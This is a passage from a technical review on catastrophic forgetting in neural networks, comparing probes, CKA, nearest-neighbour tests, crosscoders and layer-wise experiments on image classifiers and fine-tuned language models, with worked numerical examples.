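Real networks also show a mismatch between CKA and probe accuracy. Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They tested probes for the first task on each of the network's blocks (groups of layers) and compared the results with the CKA scores that Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu had reported for the same set-up.

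| Block | Probe before task 2 | Probe after task 2 | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

CKA is 0.78 in the fourth block and 0.31 in the fifth, but probe scores fall by about 1 point in both. A new readout could evidently handle most of the change in the fifth block. The probe results don't establish how much the network remembered, though, because Davari and colleagues did not test a network trained only on the second task. Early layers may keep their scores because training on almost any set of photographs produces edge and texture detectors.

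Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, propose a measure that corrects for more than rotation and uniform scaling. Like Filus and colleagues, they find the best linear map from the new activations to the old ones, but they then take the largest distance left between the mapped and old activations for any of the task's inputs. This distance is zero when a feature's vector only grows or shrinks and positive when it vanishes, so it distinguishes the cases that CKA confuses.

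They derived an upper bound on the discrepancy for ReLU networks. The bound rises as the network learns more tasks, then levels off. It levels off sooner in higher layers and later in wider networks, and its final value is proportional to the length of the layer's largest activation. In their experiments, higher layers had larger activations, so they concluded that these layers forget more and faster. This agrees with the pattern in the ResNet blocks, but a rising upper bound does not prove that the discrepancy itself rises.

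If the discrepancy between a layer's old and new activations is small, a linear probe on the new activations can do about as well as one on the old activations. The new probe may also do about as well when the discrepancy is large, because the layer can lose information unrelated to the task's labels. The discrepancy will also be small if the network loses features and then relearns them on later tasks, so a small value doesn't show that the network kept them throughout.

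### Nearest neighbours and speed of relearning

A nearest-neighbour test classifies an image by the labels of the stored images whose activations are closest to its own. It has no weights to train, so badly chosen training settings can't explain a poor result. Hess and colleagues repeated their main measurements with 20 neighbours and found lower accuracies but the same trends, so their conclusions don't depend on how they trained the probes.

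A nearest-neighbour test can succeed where a linear probe fails. If one class has activations near −1 and 1 on a line and the other has activations near 0, an activation's nearest neighbours identify its class, but no single threshold separates the two classes. The test can also fail where a probe succeeds, because the features that vary most have the most effect on distances. If training makes an irrelevant feature such as brightness a hundred times stronger, an image's nearest neighbours will be those with similar brightness, whatever they show, while a linear probe can ignore brightness. A drop in nearest-neighbour accuracy alone may therefore mean only that the relative strength of features has changed.

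Davari and colleagues used a simpler version that compares each image with the average activation of each class. They computed these averages from five images per class, after training on all ten CIFAR-100 tasks with the contrastive loss. Accuracy on the first task was 48.0%. They call this ability to recover an old task from very few examples "fast remembering". Replay with the same number of stored images reached 52.1%, but needed the images throughout training.

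Relearning speed, the older test that Hetherington and Seidenberg used, can detect traces in every layer, including weak or non-linear ones that no linear probe can detect. It is more sensitive than a probe, but it makes it even harder to tell where the knowledge comes from.

A network that quickly relearns task A after training on task B may still have kept little of what it learned from A. Suppose it needs 100 steps to relearn A, while an untrained network needs 1,000 and a network trained only on B needs 120. Of the 900 steps saved, the earlier training on A accounts for only 20, and general features from B account for the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that networks get better at learning unfamiliar tasks from a few examples as they learn more tasks, so some speed-up is likely even without any memory of A.

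Slow relearning can make the loss look larger than it is. A network may have kept traces of A but become slower at learning anything, as the language models of Ren and colleagues did. A second comparison would help, in which the same network learns a new task about as difficult as A. If it relearns A much faster than it learns the new task, and faster than a network that never trained on A learns A, that is good evidence that something from A has survived.

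## Tracking single features through the layers of a network

Probes, similarity scores and relearning tests measure what a whole layer retains. To find out whether a single feature weakened or changed direction, researchers need its vector before and after training on task B. In a toy model, they can read this vector directly from the weights, but in a trained network they have to estimate it from the activations.

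### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a layer's activation a(x) into a long list of numbers, most of them zero:

f(x) = g(W a(x) + b)

W and b are adjustable weights. The function g is either a ReLU or a TopK function, which keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

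â(x) = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_N(x)d_N + c

Apart from the constant c, this is the formula for an activation as a sum of features. The vectors dᵢ are the estimated feature vectors, and the numbers fᵢ(x) are the estimated feature activations. Together, the N vectors are called the dictionary, which usually has more entries than the layer has neurons. In the basic version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_N‖d_N‖)

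The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it expensive to use many entries at once.

The sparsity penalty determines which directions the dictionary learns. Suppose the vectors for yellow and curved are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and most objects are either yellow or curved but not both. A dictionary with these two directions can represent each of those objects using only one direction. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two directions for each, so its penalty is higher. If yellow and curved always occurred together, the best dictionary might have a single direction for both.

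### One dictionary for several checkpoints

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that features cannot be compared directly between dictionaries learned separately at different checkpoints (saved copies of a network). For example, if a researcher trained one sparse autoencoder on a network saved after task A and another on the same network saved after task B, entry 17 in the first autoencoder's dictionary would have no connection to entry 17 in the second's.

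Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, solved this problem with the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several layers or models at once. For checkpoints 1 to T, the encoder adds up contributions from all of them:

f(x) = g(W¹a¹(x) + W²a²(x) + … + Wᵀaᵀ(x) + b)

Each checkpoint t has its own decoder, with its own vector dᵢᵗ for every feature i, but all the decoders use the same feature activations f(x). The crosscoder thus treats two vectors as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs, even if they point in different directions. It can therefore follow a feature whose vector rotates between checkpoints, which makes it suitable for studying forgetting.

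Training minimises the reconstruction errors of all the checkpoints plus

λ × the sum of fᵢ (‖dᵢ¹‖ + ‖dᵢ²‖ + … + ‖dᵢᵀ‖) over all features i

Lindsey and colleagues add up the lengths of a feature's vectors, rather than joining the vectors into one long vector and taking its length. Suppose a feature has length 1 at one checkpoint and 0.1 at another. The small vector raises the sum of the lengths from 1 to 1.1, but raises the length of the combined vector only from 1 to 1.005. Adding the lengths pushes small vectors toward zero much more strongly, which helps identify features that only one checkpoint has.

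In a preliminary test, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of two versions of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Between four and five thousand features were almost entirely specific to each version, and most of the rest were shared. Each shared feature had a vector in both versions, and the two vectors nearly always pointed in similar directions, but for a few thousand features their correlation was very low or even negative.

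Because all the checkpoints share the same feature activations, a crosscoder can confuse two kinds of change. Suppose the feature for yellow keeps its vector φ but comes to respond only to yellow metal, and half of its mean squared activation used to come from metal objects. If the shared activation still follows the old pattern, the best-fitting vector for the later checkpoint is

d = φ × (average of old activation × new activation) / (average of old activation²) = ½φ

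The feature no longer responds to bananas, but it still responds to taxis with a vector as long as before. This makes the feature appear to have faded to half its length.

An alternative is to train a dictionary on the original network and then fine-tune it along with the network, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Each entry then has a known starting point, and its activations can change during fine-tuning.

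### A vision transformer trained on five tasks

Masip and colleagues used crosscoders to follow features in a small vision transformer, an image classifier that divides a picture into patches and processes them together. It had six layers of 128 neurons. They trained it from scratch on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in this order:

1. dog and truck
2. cat and automobile
3. horse and bird
4. frog and deer
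5. airplane and ship

The researchers gave each task its own output head and trained the network for 100 passes through each task's images. They used no weight decay, so it cannot have caused any fading. They repeated the procedure with four random seeds.

After the last task, they trained crosscoders on the five saved checkpoints, using images from all the tasks. The dictionary had 192 entries, of which only six could be active at a time. For each task, they ranked the features by their importance right after training on that task. Importance is βγ, where β is the average product of the feature's activation and the label, and γ is the feature's weight in the head's score. They then followed the five most important features.

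In the last layer, these features' vectors grew while the network learned their task and mostly shrank during later tasks. Their γs also fell, and so did accuracy. Normalised capacity, which measures overlap regardless of vector length, stayed largely stable. The researchers concluded that the changes were more consistent with fading and misalignment than with overlap.

The exception was that the vectors for the first task grew after the second task. Both tasks require telling an animal from a vehicle, and Masip and colleagues found that the same features contributed to both in similar ways. No later task requires this distinction, so a feature that separates animals from vehicles would be uninformative from the third task on, though it would remain active.

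Many of the important features seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass. This makes sense for the first task, since asphalt helps distinguish a truck from a dog. Forgetting in this experiment was therefore partly the loss of shortcuts that happened to predict the label.

With a single head for all ten classes, lengths and γs fell less sharply, but normalised capacity was more sensitive to new tasks, so overlap seemed to matter more. The γs declined gradually even though a shared head actively suppresses old classes. Masip and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy complicates the dynamics, but they do not resolve the question.

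### What the rebuilt head can show

γ can fall because a feature's vector has become shorter or because it has turned away from the readout. To separate these explanations, Masip and colleagues built a new head for each old task by adding up the features' vectors from the later checkpoint, each weighted by its original importance. They reasoned that this would restore the original alignment, so accuracy should recover unless the features had lost capacity. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others, and they concluded that fading was the main cause.

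The recipe works if all the vectors have rotated together, because the new head rotates with them. Its failure is therefore evidence that such a rotation was not the whole problem. But the failure does not show that the features had become unreadable, because the recipe itself makes fading worse.

Suppose two equally important features have vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the old head gives both the same weight. If the second vector fades to length ½, the old head weights the features 2 to 1. The rebuilt head is the sum of the two current vectors, so its inner product is 1 with the first and ¼ with the second. This weights the features 4 to 1, which is further from the correct balance than keeping the old head. Without noise, a newly fitted readout would double the weight on the faded direction and restore the balance exactly.

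The recipe may also get signs wrong. If the labels are +1 and −1, a feature that counts against the positive class can have both a negative β and a negative γ. Their product is positive, so the rebuilt head would add the feature when it should subtract it. This can't happen if the labels are 0 and 1, because β can't be negative.

Two other checks would be more informative. A linear probe would show whether the faded features could still support the old classification. Dividing γ by the vector's length would isolate rotation, because γ is the product of the readout's length, the vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if γ fell by 60% while the vector shrank by 20%, the cosine must have halved.

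Stable normalised capacity cannot replace this check, because it does not involve the head. For example, 192 random directions in 128 dimensions would have an average normalised capacity of about 0.4. If training replaced them all with new random directions, this average would hardly change, but every readout would fail.

Fading alone also does not explain why accuracy fell. If all the features for a task shrink by the same factor, the class with the higher score usually stays the same. The standard vision transformer normalises activations before the head, which cancels a uniform change in length. For fading to cause errors, the features must shrink by different amounts, or shrink relative to something else in the layer, which could be noise or new features with a non-zero γ for the old head. An average over the five most important old features would not reveal those new features.

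### Can a crosscoder create fading?

The crosscoder's own penalty also shrinks vectors. Consider one feature whose activation is always 1 when it is present and whose true length is L. If the crosscoder estimates its length as r, the error and penalty are

(L − r)² + λr

This is smallest at r = L − λ/2, or at zero if L is less than λ/2. The penalty thus shortens every vector longer than λ/2 by the same amount. The table shows the effect for λ = 0.4.

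| True length | Estimated length | Apparent loss compared with length 1 | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call the last case "complete shrinkage", where a feature that is only weaker in one model appears to be absent from it. They also identify a second artefact, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different entries for the same feature in different models. In the vision transformer, one entry might stand for asphalt in the first two checkpoints and another in the last three. The first entry would then seem to fade while the second grew, even if the network's encoding of asphalt never changed.

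Minder and colleagues devised a test for both artefacts, which they call latent scaling. They take an entry that seems to exist only in one model and find the multiple of its vector that best explains the other model's activations. If this multiple is close to zero, the feature is specific to the first model. Otherwise, they check whether the feature is in the reconstruction error, which means the penalty has shrunk its vector to zero, or in the reconstruction, which means other entries represent it instead.

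They applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. A crosscoder with the usual length penalty produced 3,176 entries that seemed specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. They then trained a second crosscoder without that penalty, using a method called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active entries in each batch of text. Most of the entries that seemed chat-specific in this second crosscoder passed the test.

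In the second crosscoder, the relative length of a feature's vectors also predicted how much the feature affected the model's behaviour. The researchers added the chat model's features to the base model's activations, fed the result into the chat model's later layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. For the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the selected features with the highest relative length closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the usual penalty, relative length did not identify the features that affected behaviour most.

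This makes it less likely that the penalty produced the fading in the vision transformer. Masip and colleagues used a TopK function, like the better of the two crosscoders, and kept a small penalty of at most λ = 0.001. By the formula above, this penalty would subtract only 0.0005 from a vector's length. The effect would be larger if typical activations were far below 1, but complete shrinkage is probably not the main explanation.

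The other problems are harder to dismiss. Minder and colleagues expect competition between entries to reduce decoupling, but Masip and colleagues did not test this by applying latent scaling to their own crosscoders. Crosscoders of this type also can't be used to distinguish a shorter vector from a feature that has become more selective. Similarly, Minder and colleagues cite as a significant limitation that they cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that responds to different inputs.

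The small dictionary may also matter. In Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues' *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, features specific to one of two language models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated things. A toy model reproduced the difference when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for entries. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so a specific feature has to explain more of one model's activity to get an entry.

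The competition is even more uneven with five checkpoints and only six active entries. A feature that all five networks encode can reduce five reconstruction errors, whereas a feature found only in the first network can reduce one. The crosscoder may therefore merge task-specific features with others or leave them out. This bias could also help explain why the most important features remained active across tasks and often represented common backgrounds. The encoder combines all five checkpoints, so an entry can also stay active because an early network responds to the image, even if later ones no longer do.

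Choosing the most important features at a particular checkpoint creates a further bias. Importance depends on γ, which tends to be larger when the vector is longer. If random errors made each estimated length slightly too high at some checkpoints and too low at others, the selected features would disproportionately be those with lengths overestimated at the selection checkpoint. Their lengths would seem to rise before that checkpoint and fall after it, even if the true lengths were constant. Using half of the images to select features and the other half to measure them would remove some of this bias.

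Masip and colleagues acknowledge that dictionaries trained with different seeds can contain different features, and that one feature may be split across several entries, such as "yellow" into "yellow fruit" and "yellow vehicle". They have not tested how much their results depend on this. Each of their four seeds changed both the network and the crosscoder, so variation between seeds cannot be traced to either one. Training several crosscoders on the *same* network would show how stable the estimated lengths are.

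In the feature-reader model, if each new task had two readouts pointing in random directions in a layer of 128 neurons, it would remove on average 2/128 of the squared length of an uninformative vector. After four later tasks, the vector would still have about 97% of its length. A sharp drop must therefore involve something this calculation leaves out, such as non-random readouts, changes in earlier layers or errors in the crosscoder. The experiment doesn't establish fading as the cause of forgetting in the vision transformer, though it is a reasonable hypothesis.

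### Where in the network the damage occurs

A last-layer feature can fade because an earlier layer no longer provides the inputs it depends on, so even an accurate crosscoder for the last layer would not show where the damage began. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu looked for the layers responsible by freezing and replacing parts of a VGG, a ResNet and a DenseNet. They trained these image classifiers on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate head for each set. The VGG had five stages (blocks of layers), and the other two networks had four each.

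Freezing only the lowest stages after task A and training the rest on task B hardly reduced accuracy on B. The network could therefore reuse its early features from task A for task B. This result alone doesn't show that those features stay the same when training is free to change them.

In a resetting experiment, they trained a network on both tasks as usual, then restored some stages to their state before task B. Restoring the highest stages raised accuracy on task A much more than restoring the same number of low ones. This is stronger evidence that the early features remained usable, because the restored high stages had to work with the low stages' new output.

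They also froze the low stages as they were after task B, restored the others, and retrained those on task A. Retraining only the top few stages recovered nearly all the original accuracy on task A. In some cases accuracy exceeded its original level, so training on B may have improved some of the intermediate features.

**Comparing subspaces.** For each layer, they found the k directions in which the activations for a task varied most. They compared two sets of directions by the score

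(1/k) × the sum of (vᵢ · uⱼ)² over all pairs of directions

The score is 1 if both sets span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are at right angles. If each set has one direction and the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the score is 0.25. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu used as many directions as were needed to capture 80% of the variance in the last layer, which was three for the ResNet and four for the VGG.

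In the low layers, all the subspaces were similar. In the high layers, training on B moved the activations for A's images into much the same subspace as those for B's images. By this score, the activations for A's images were then more similar to B's activations than to their own from before training on B. The researchers call this the erasure of task A's subspace.

"Erasure" overstates what the score measures. Three directions can hold most of the variance without holding most of the information about the labels, because a feature that accounts for little of the variance can still be very informative. The researchers' own readout test also found that much of the information survived somewhere in the network. After training on B, they fitted a linear readout for task A to the activations of all the layers together, and did the same with an untrained network as a control.

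| Network | Output before task B | Output after task B | New readout after task B | New readout, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

The new readout recovered 83% of the lost accuracy in the DenseNet, 93% in the ResNet and 96% in the VGG. Before task B, such a readout relied mostly on the final layers. After it, the readout relied less on those and more on earlier layers, so information that had become harder to use near the output was still available there.

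The control rules out the possibility that any large set of random features would do as well, but the network may instead have learned these features from task B, which also consists of photographs of animals and vehicles. Showing that it retained them from task A would require the exclusion baseline that Hess and colleagues used, in this case a network trained only on task B.

*Forgetting is Not Erasure* develops the reset test further. It combines the early layers of an updated network with the late layers of its predecessor, sometimes with a small task-specific correction between them. It attributes a significant part of apparent forgetting to a change in the form of the early layers' output, which is still useful for the old task but no longer fits the later layers.

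Protection against forgetting had its largest effect in the high layers, where even a small amount made the activations for task A more stable. Replay moved the two tasks' activations in these layers into more nearly perpendicular subspaces. Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, which penalise changes to important weights, instead kept the subspaces similar, so the tasks continued to share features there.

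### Early layers that gain capacity

Masip and colleagues also trained crosscoders on the first and fourth of the transformer's six layers. In both layers, the important features gained allocated capacity and their vectors grew longer as the network learned new tasks. They contrast this with the view that early layers remain stable, but call their result tentative.

The two findings may be compatible. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu judged stability partly by CKA, which ignores uniform scaling, and partly by whether old high layers could still use the low ones. Early features could grow substantially and still pass both tests. Edges and textures are useful for nearly every photograph, so training on a new task may strengthen them. This growth would not necessarily help the old task, since a later layer fitted to the features' old lengths may respond too strongly.

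Masip and colleagues describe a feature in a middle layer and one in the last layer that may be the same feature, since both seemed to respond to flat surfaces such as floors. They suggest that it faded in the last layer but remained available in the middle one, where a future method might recover it. Separate crosscoders produced the two features, so the match is based only on visual inspection of a few images. A single crosscoder trained on both layers would test the match better. Lindsey and colleagues first proposed crosscoders to study several layers together in this way.

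### Deeper networks

The finding that a network's *high layers* change most is different from the claim that networks with *more layers* forget more. Masip and colleagues tested the second claim by adding layers to the encoder of their toy model. The new layers were linear, so they did not let the model compute anything new, but they changed how gradient descent moved the feature vectors. When the tasks shared all their features, the deeper models lost almost all of the old features' capacity.

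With the added layers, even tasks with no features in common interfered, although they don't in the one-layer model, because the added layers have weights that all the features share. The features lost little capacity and their vectors grew, but the old readouts no longer matched them.

A small example shows how growth can cause this. Suppose the first layer encodes one feature from task A as (1, 0) and one from task B as (0.6, 0.8), and a second layer initially passes both on unchanged. Task A's readout is (1, 0). Task B's readout is (0.6, 0.8), which returns the value of B's feature, but task B requires twice that value. Suppose also that training on B never includes A's feature and changes only the second layer. This training adds (0.6, 0.8) to the vector for B's feature. Because the two features overlap in the first layer, it also adds 0.6 times as much to the vector for A's feature.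 That vector becomes (1.36, 0.48), which is 44% longer, and task A's readout returns 1.36 times the correct value.

Depth can compound such changes. If each of four layers stretches a vector by 10%, it ends up 46% longer, and if each shrinks it by 10%, it ends up 34% shorter. A single layer can lengthen a vector as easily as shorten it, so depth does not always favour fading, contrary to what Masip and colleagues expected. When the tasks shared no features, the vectors grew. Whether depth makes features fade therefore seems to depend on how the new task changes the shared weights.

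Masip and colleagues also cite two studies of larger networks, Guha and Lakshman (2024) and Lu et al. (2024), to support the view that depth makes forgetting worse. The linear model offers one possible mechanism, but real networks also have non-linear functions and often have shortcuts around layers, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

### Wider networks

Width usually has the opposite effect. Masip and colleagues list Mirzadeh and co-authors (2022) and Guha and Lakshman among those who found that wider networks forget less. The usual explanation is that a very wide network can learn a task with only small changes to each weight, which is known as lazy training. Masip and colleagues add that a wider layer has more directions in which an old feature can lie without overlapping the new readouts.

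In the feature-reader model, this second benefit shrinks as the layer grows. In a layer of 20 neurons, an uninformative feature loses on average 25% of its squared length to five random readouts. The loss falls to 12.5% with 40 neurons and 6.25% with 80, so each doubling reduces the loss by half as much as the one before. The title of Guha and Lakshman's *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* suggests a similar limit, though this calculation is not their argument.

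How useful width appears to be also depends on how forgetting is measured. In Davari and colleagues' ResNets, extra width improved the accuracy of a newly trained probe but hardly changed the network's own accuracy. Following individual features in narrow and wide versions of the same network would help show whether the wider one keeps more of its old features or learns better general ones. The crosscoder's dictionary would have to grow with the layer. Otherwise, the wider network would have more features for each dictionary entry, and the crosscoder might make them look less distinct than they are.

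## Whether fine-tuned language models lose features or stop using them

Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that several language models, including BLOOMZ and LLaMA, lost general knowledge and reasoning ability as they learned one set of instructions after another. The study measured these losses in the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the models lost the underlying features or stopped using them.

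### What is different about language models

A language model draws every answer from the same vocabulary of tokens, so all its tasks share an output head, and only the prompt distinguishes them. If the model mistakes one task for another, it can fail with all its features intact. It can also fail by giving the right answer in the wrong format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on Greek and traced an apparent loss of common sense to the format of their answers. The only ability the models had clearly lost was keeping to the required format.

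Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total that all later layers read. Many later layers may therefore read the same feature, and any of them can become misaligned with it.

Pretraining also covers much of what any later task needs. Almost any new text uses ordinary words and grammar, so many old features stay in use during fine-tuning. The exclusion baseline therefore requires pretraining a second model without the old material, which takes a lot of compute. Researchers can avoid this by using invented facts, which a model can't learn from any other text.

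Researchers can also test a language model by changing its prompt, which they could not do with the image classifiers. This leaves the weights unchanged, so if the right answer returns, the whole path from the stored information to the output still works. Probes and relearning tests cannot show this, because a probe can detect information that no longer reaches the output, and retraining may repair a broken path.

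### Facts that come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The model first read statements about these people and then learned to answer questions about them, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" It then learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people.

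Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then retrained saved copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The copy saved after 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the one saved at the end of the new training scored 96%.

This is strong evidence that the facts survived in the weights. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could not have supplied the missing answers, and a model that had never read the biographies would have scored close to zero. But the retraining used half of the old questions, which comes to 300,000 if there was one question per attribute, so the experiment does not show how little practice would have brought the facts back.

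Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a task. That explanation seems incomplete, because the old and new tasks used the same kinds of questions in the same format. The lowest layers seem to matter, since freezing them during the new training raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, by contrast, found most of the damage in the highest layers of their image classifiers.

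### How one shift can hide many facts

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes a way for many facts to become inaccessible at once. The researchers invented two groups of people, A and B, and assigned each group a different half of the possible answers to each question. They pretrained a small transformer on both groups, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about group A fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% although those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined to 75%.

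At the start of fine-tuning, the model has to learn that the answer for every new person lies in B's half. Questions about A have the same wording, so this training shifts their activations in the same direction as those for questions about B. Suppose that for a question about A, the right answer scores 5, the best wrong answer in A's half scores 3, and the best answer in B's half scores 1. If the shift adds 6 to every score in B's half, the model chooses an answer from B's half with a score of 7, but the right answer still leads A's half by 5 to 3. The researchers observed this pattern in a transformer without feed-forward layers. At its lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of the facts about A, but the right answer still ranked first within A's half for 86% of the facts about A.

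Normalisation makes the shift more harmful. Before the output head, the network rescales each activation to a fixed length, say 1. If the part that identifies the fact has length 5, then without a shift, rescaling gives it a length of 1. If training adds a shift of length 12 at right angles to that part, the total length is 13, and rescaling shrinks the part to 5/13, or about 0.38. The fact's features are weaker after normalisation even though their vectors before it have not changed. But the shift weakens what the model learns about each new person in the same way, so training eventually removes it, and the model recalls many of the facts about A again.

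To see whether this happens in an ordinary pretrained model, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked 422 old ones, such as which company makes a product. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of them. After fine-tuning, the researchers removed the strongest direction from the total change in each weight matrix, which accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size.

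| New facts about | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edit partly reverses the fine-tuning and lowered recall of the new facts, but this alone does not explain why the old facts came back. At the same stage of learning, when each model recalled 34% of the facts about real products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73%.

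Without the edit, recall of the old facts recovered only when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes. With real products, the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shift stayed useful and training did not remove it. Any new task whose examples have something useful in common might hide old facts for longer in the same way.

The slow decline after the recovery is more likely to be real loss. Each old fact drifts in its own direction, and removing the common shift doesn't undo that drift. Replaying a few examples also did little to prevent the decline. In a simple memory model with 128 old facts, replaying 16 of them raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%. A newly fitted readout might still recover some of the facts that declined.

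It is less clear that a common shift caused the sudden drop that Zheng and colleagues saw. In these experiments, old facts declined slowly and steadily when the new answers came from both halves. The new people in Zheng's biographies probably had attributes from the same lists as the old ones, so their answers would not have been concentrated in one half.

### When examples in the prompt do not help

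In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Kotha and co-authors found that a different prompt can restore abilities that a language model appears to have lost. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue something similar in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on sequences of language tasks. To describe how a model performs a task, they gave it prompts with worked examples, found the ten attention heads that contributed most to the right answers, and added up those heads' average outputs to get what they call a function vector. From changes in this vector, they conclude that fine-tuning mainly leads a model to activate the wrong function and does not overwrite the old one.

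Some of their results fit this view. In one run, a model's score on an object-counting test dropped to 67% of its original value, then rose to 122% after training on two more unrelated tasks. The score should not have recovered this way if training had overwritten the ability.

The models' scores with worked examples fit less well with the explanation that a fine-tuned model still has the right function but misreads the instruction. If that were so, five examples in the prompt should help the model find the function. But in all 12 combinations of model and task sequence, scores on four general tests fell further with examples than without, by an average of 10.7 points compared with 3.5. Before Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on classification tasks, examples raised its average score by 4.3 points. Afterwards, they lowered it by 10.8 points.

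One possible explanation is that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which it also learned in pretraining. These results do not prove that the old functions are gone, since another prompt might still work, but they give little support to the claim that they survived.

### An old skill under a new habit

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, removed neurons as well as using probes and retraining. They pretrained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, the string always contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

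After fine-tuning on such data at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the model count *a* again. Jain and colleagues chose these neurons for their effect on the old task, but removing so few is unlikely to create a counting ability that was not there. A linear probe could also usually still read the count of *a* from the model's layers. The researchers describe the new behaviour as a thin "wrapper" around the old ability.

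The ability to count a was easy to keep in this case, because it still helped the model on the new data. Even so, probe accuracy fell when the model had rarely counted b in pretraining and the researchers used the higher of two learning rates (a tenth of the pretraining rate). In another test, they built a transformer by hand to count a, so they could see exactly where its attention went. Fine-tuning moved the attention away from a only when the learning rate was high and the count of a did not help with b. The feature-reader model similarly predicts that training on a new task weakens features that are present but uninformative.

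Jain and colleagues also took models that write simple children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. As a control, they pretrained a model on stories without twists, which makes this one of the few language-model studies with an exclusion baseline. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for the control and one fine-tuning method, which started from the same level.

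| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Pretrained without twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The model that had once learned twists was ahead at first, but the samples seem to be small. Nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one sixteenth, so the gap after 30 steps may be nine stories against five. Their measurements of training error are more convincing. The fine-tuned models' error on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached. Probes also showed that fine-tuning removed hardly any information about twists at the lower learning rate and only somewhat more at the higher rate.

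### Slow loss after quick suppression

In all these studies, fine-tuning may have stopped too early for the features to disappear. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) continued training long after the old behaviour had stopped and found that the features behind it eventually disappeared.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained transformers on an invented grammar in which each symbol could be written in, for example, six ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped writing the three deleted forms. But when a deleted form appeared in their input, they represented it almost exactly like a permitted form with the same meaning and used it to predict what came next. They kept this ability for orders of magnitude more steps. Then the representations of deleted and permitted forms grew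 apart, predictions after deleted forms got worse, and linear probes showed the same decline.

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise in the weight updates, and they can test this using the effect of the learning rate. Their optimiser, Adam, makes each step roughly the size of the learning rate η.

- If the steps keep going in the same direction, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps, so it takes D/η steps to move a distance D.
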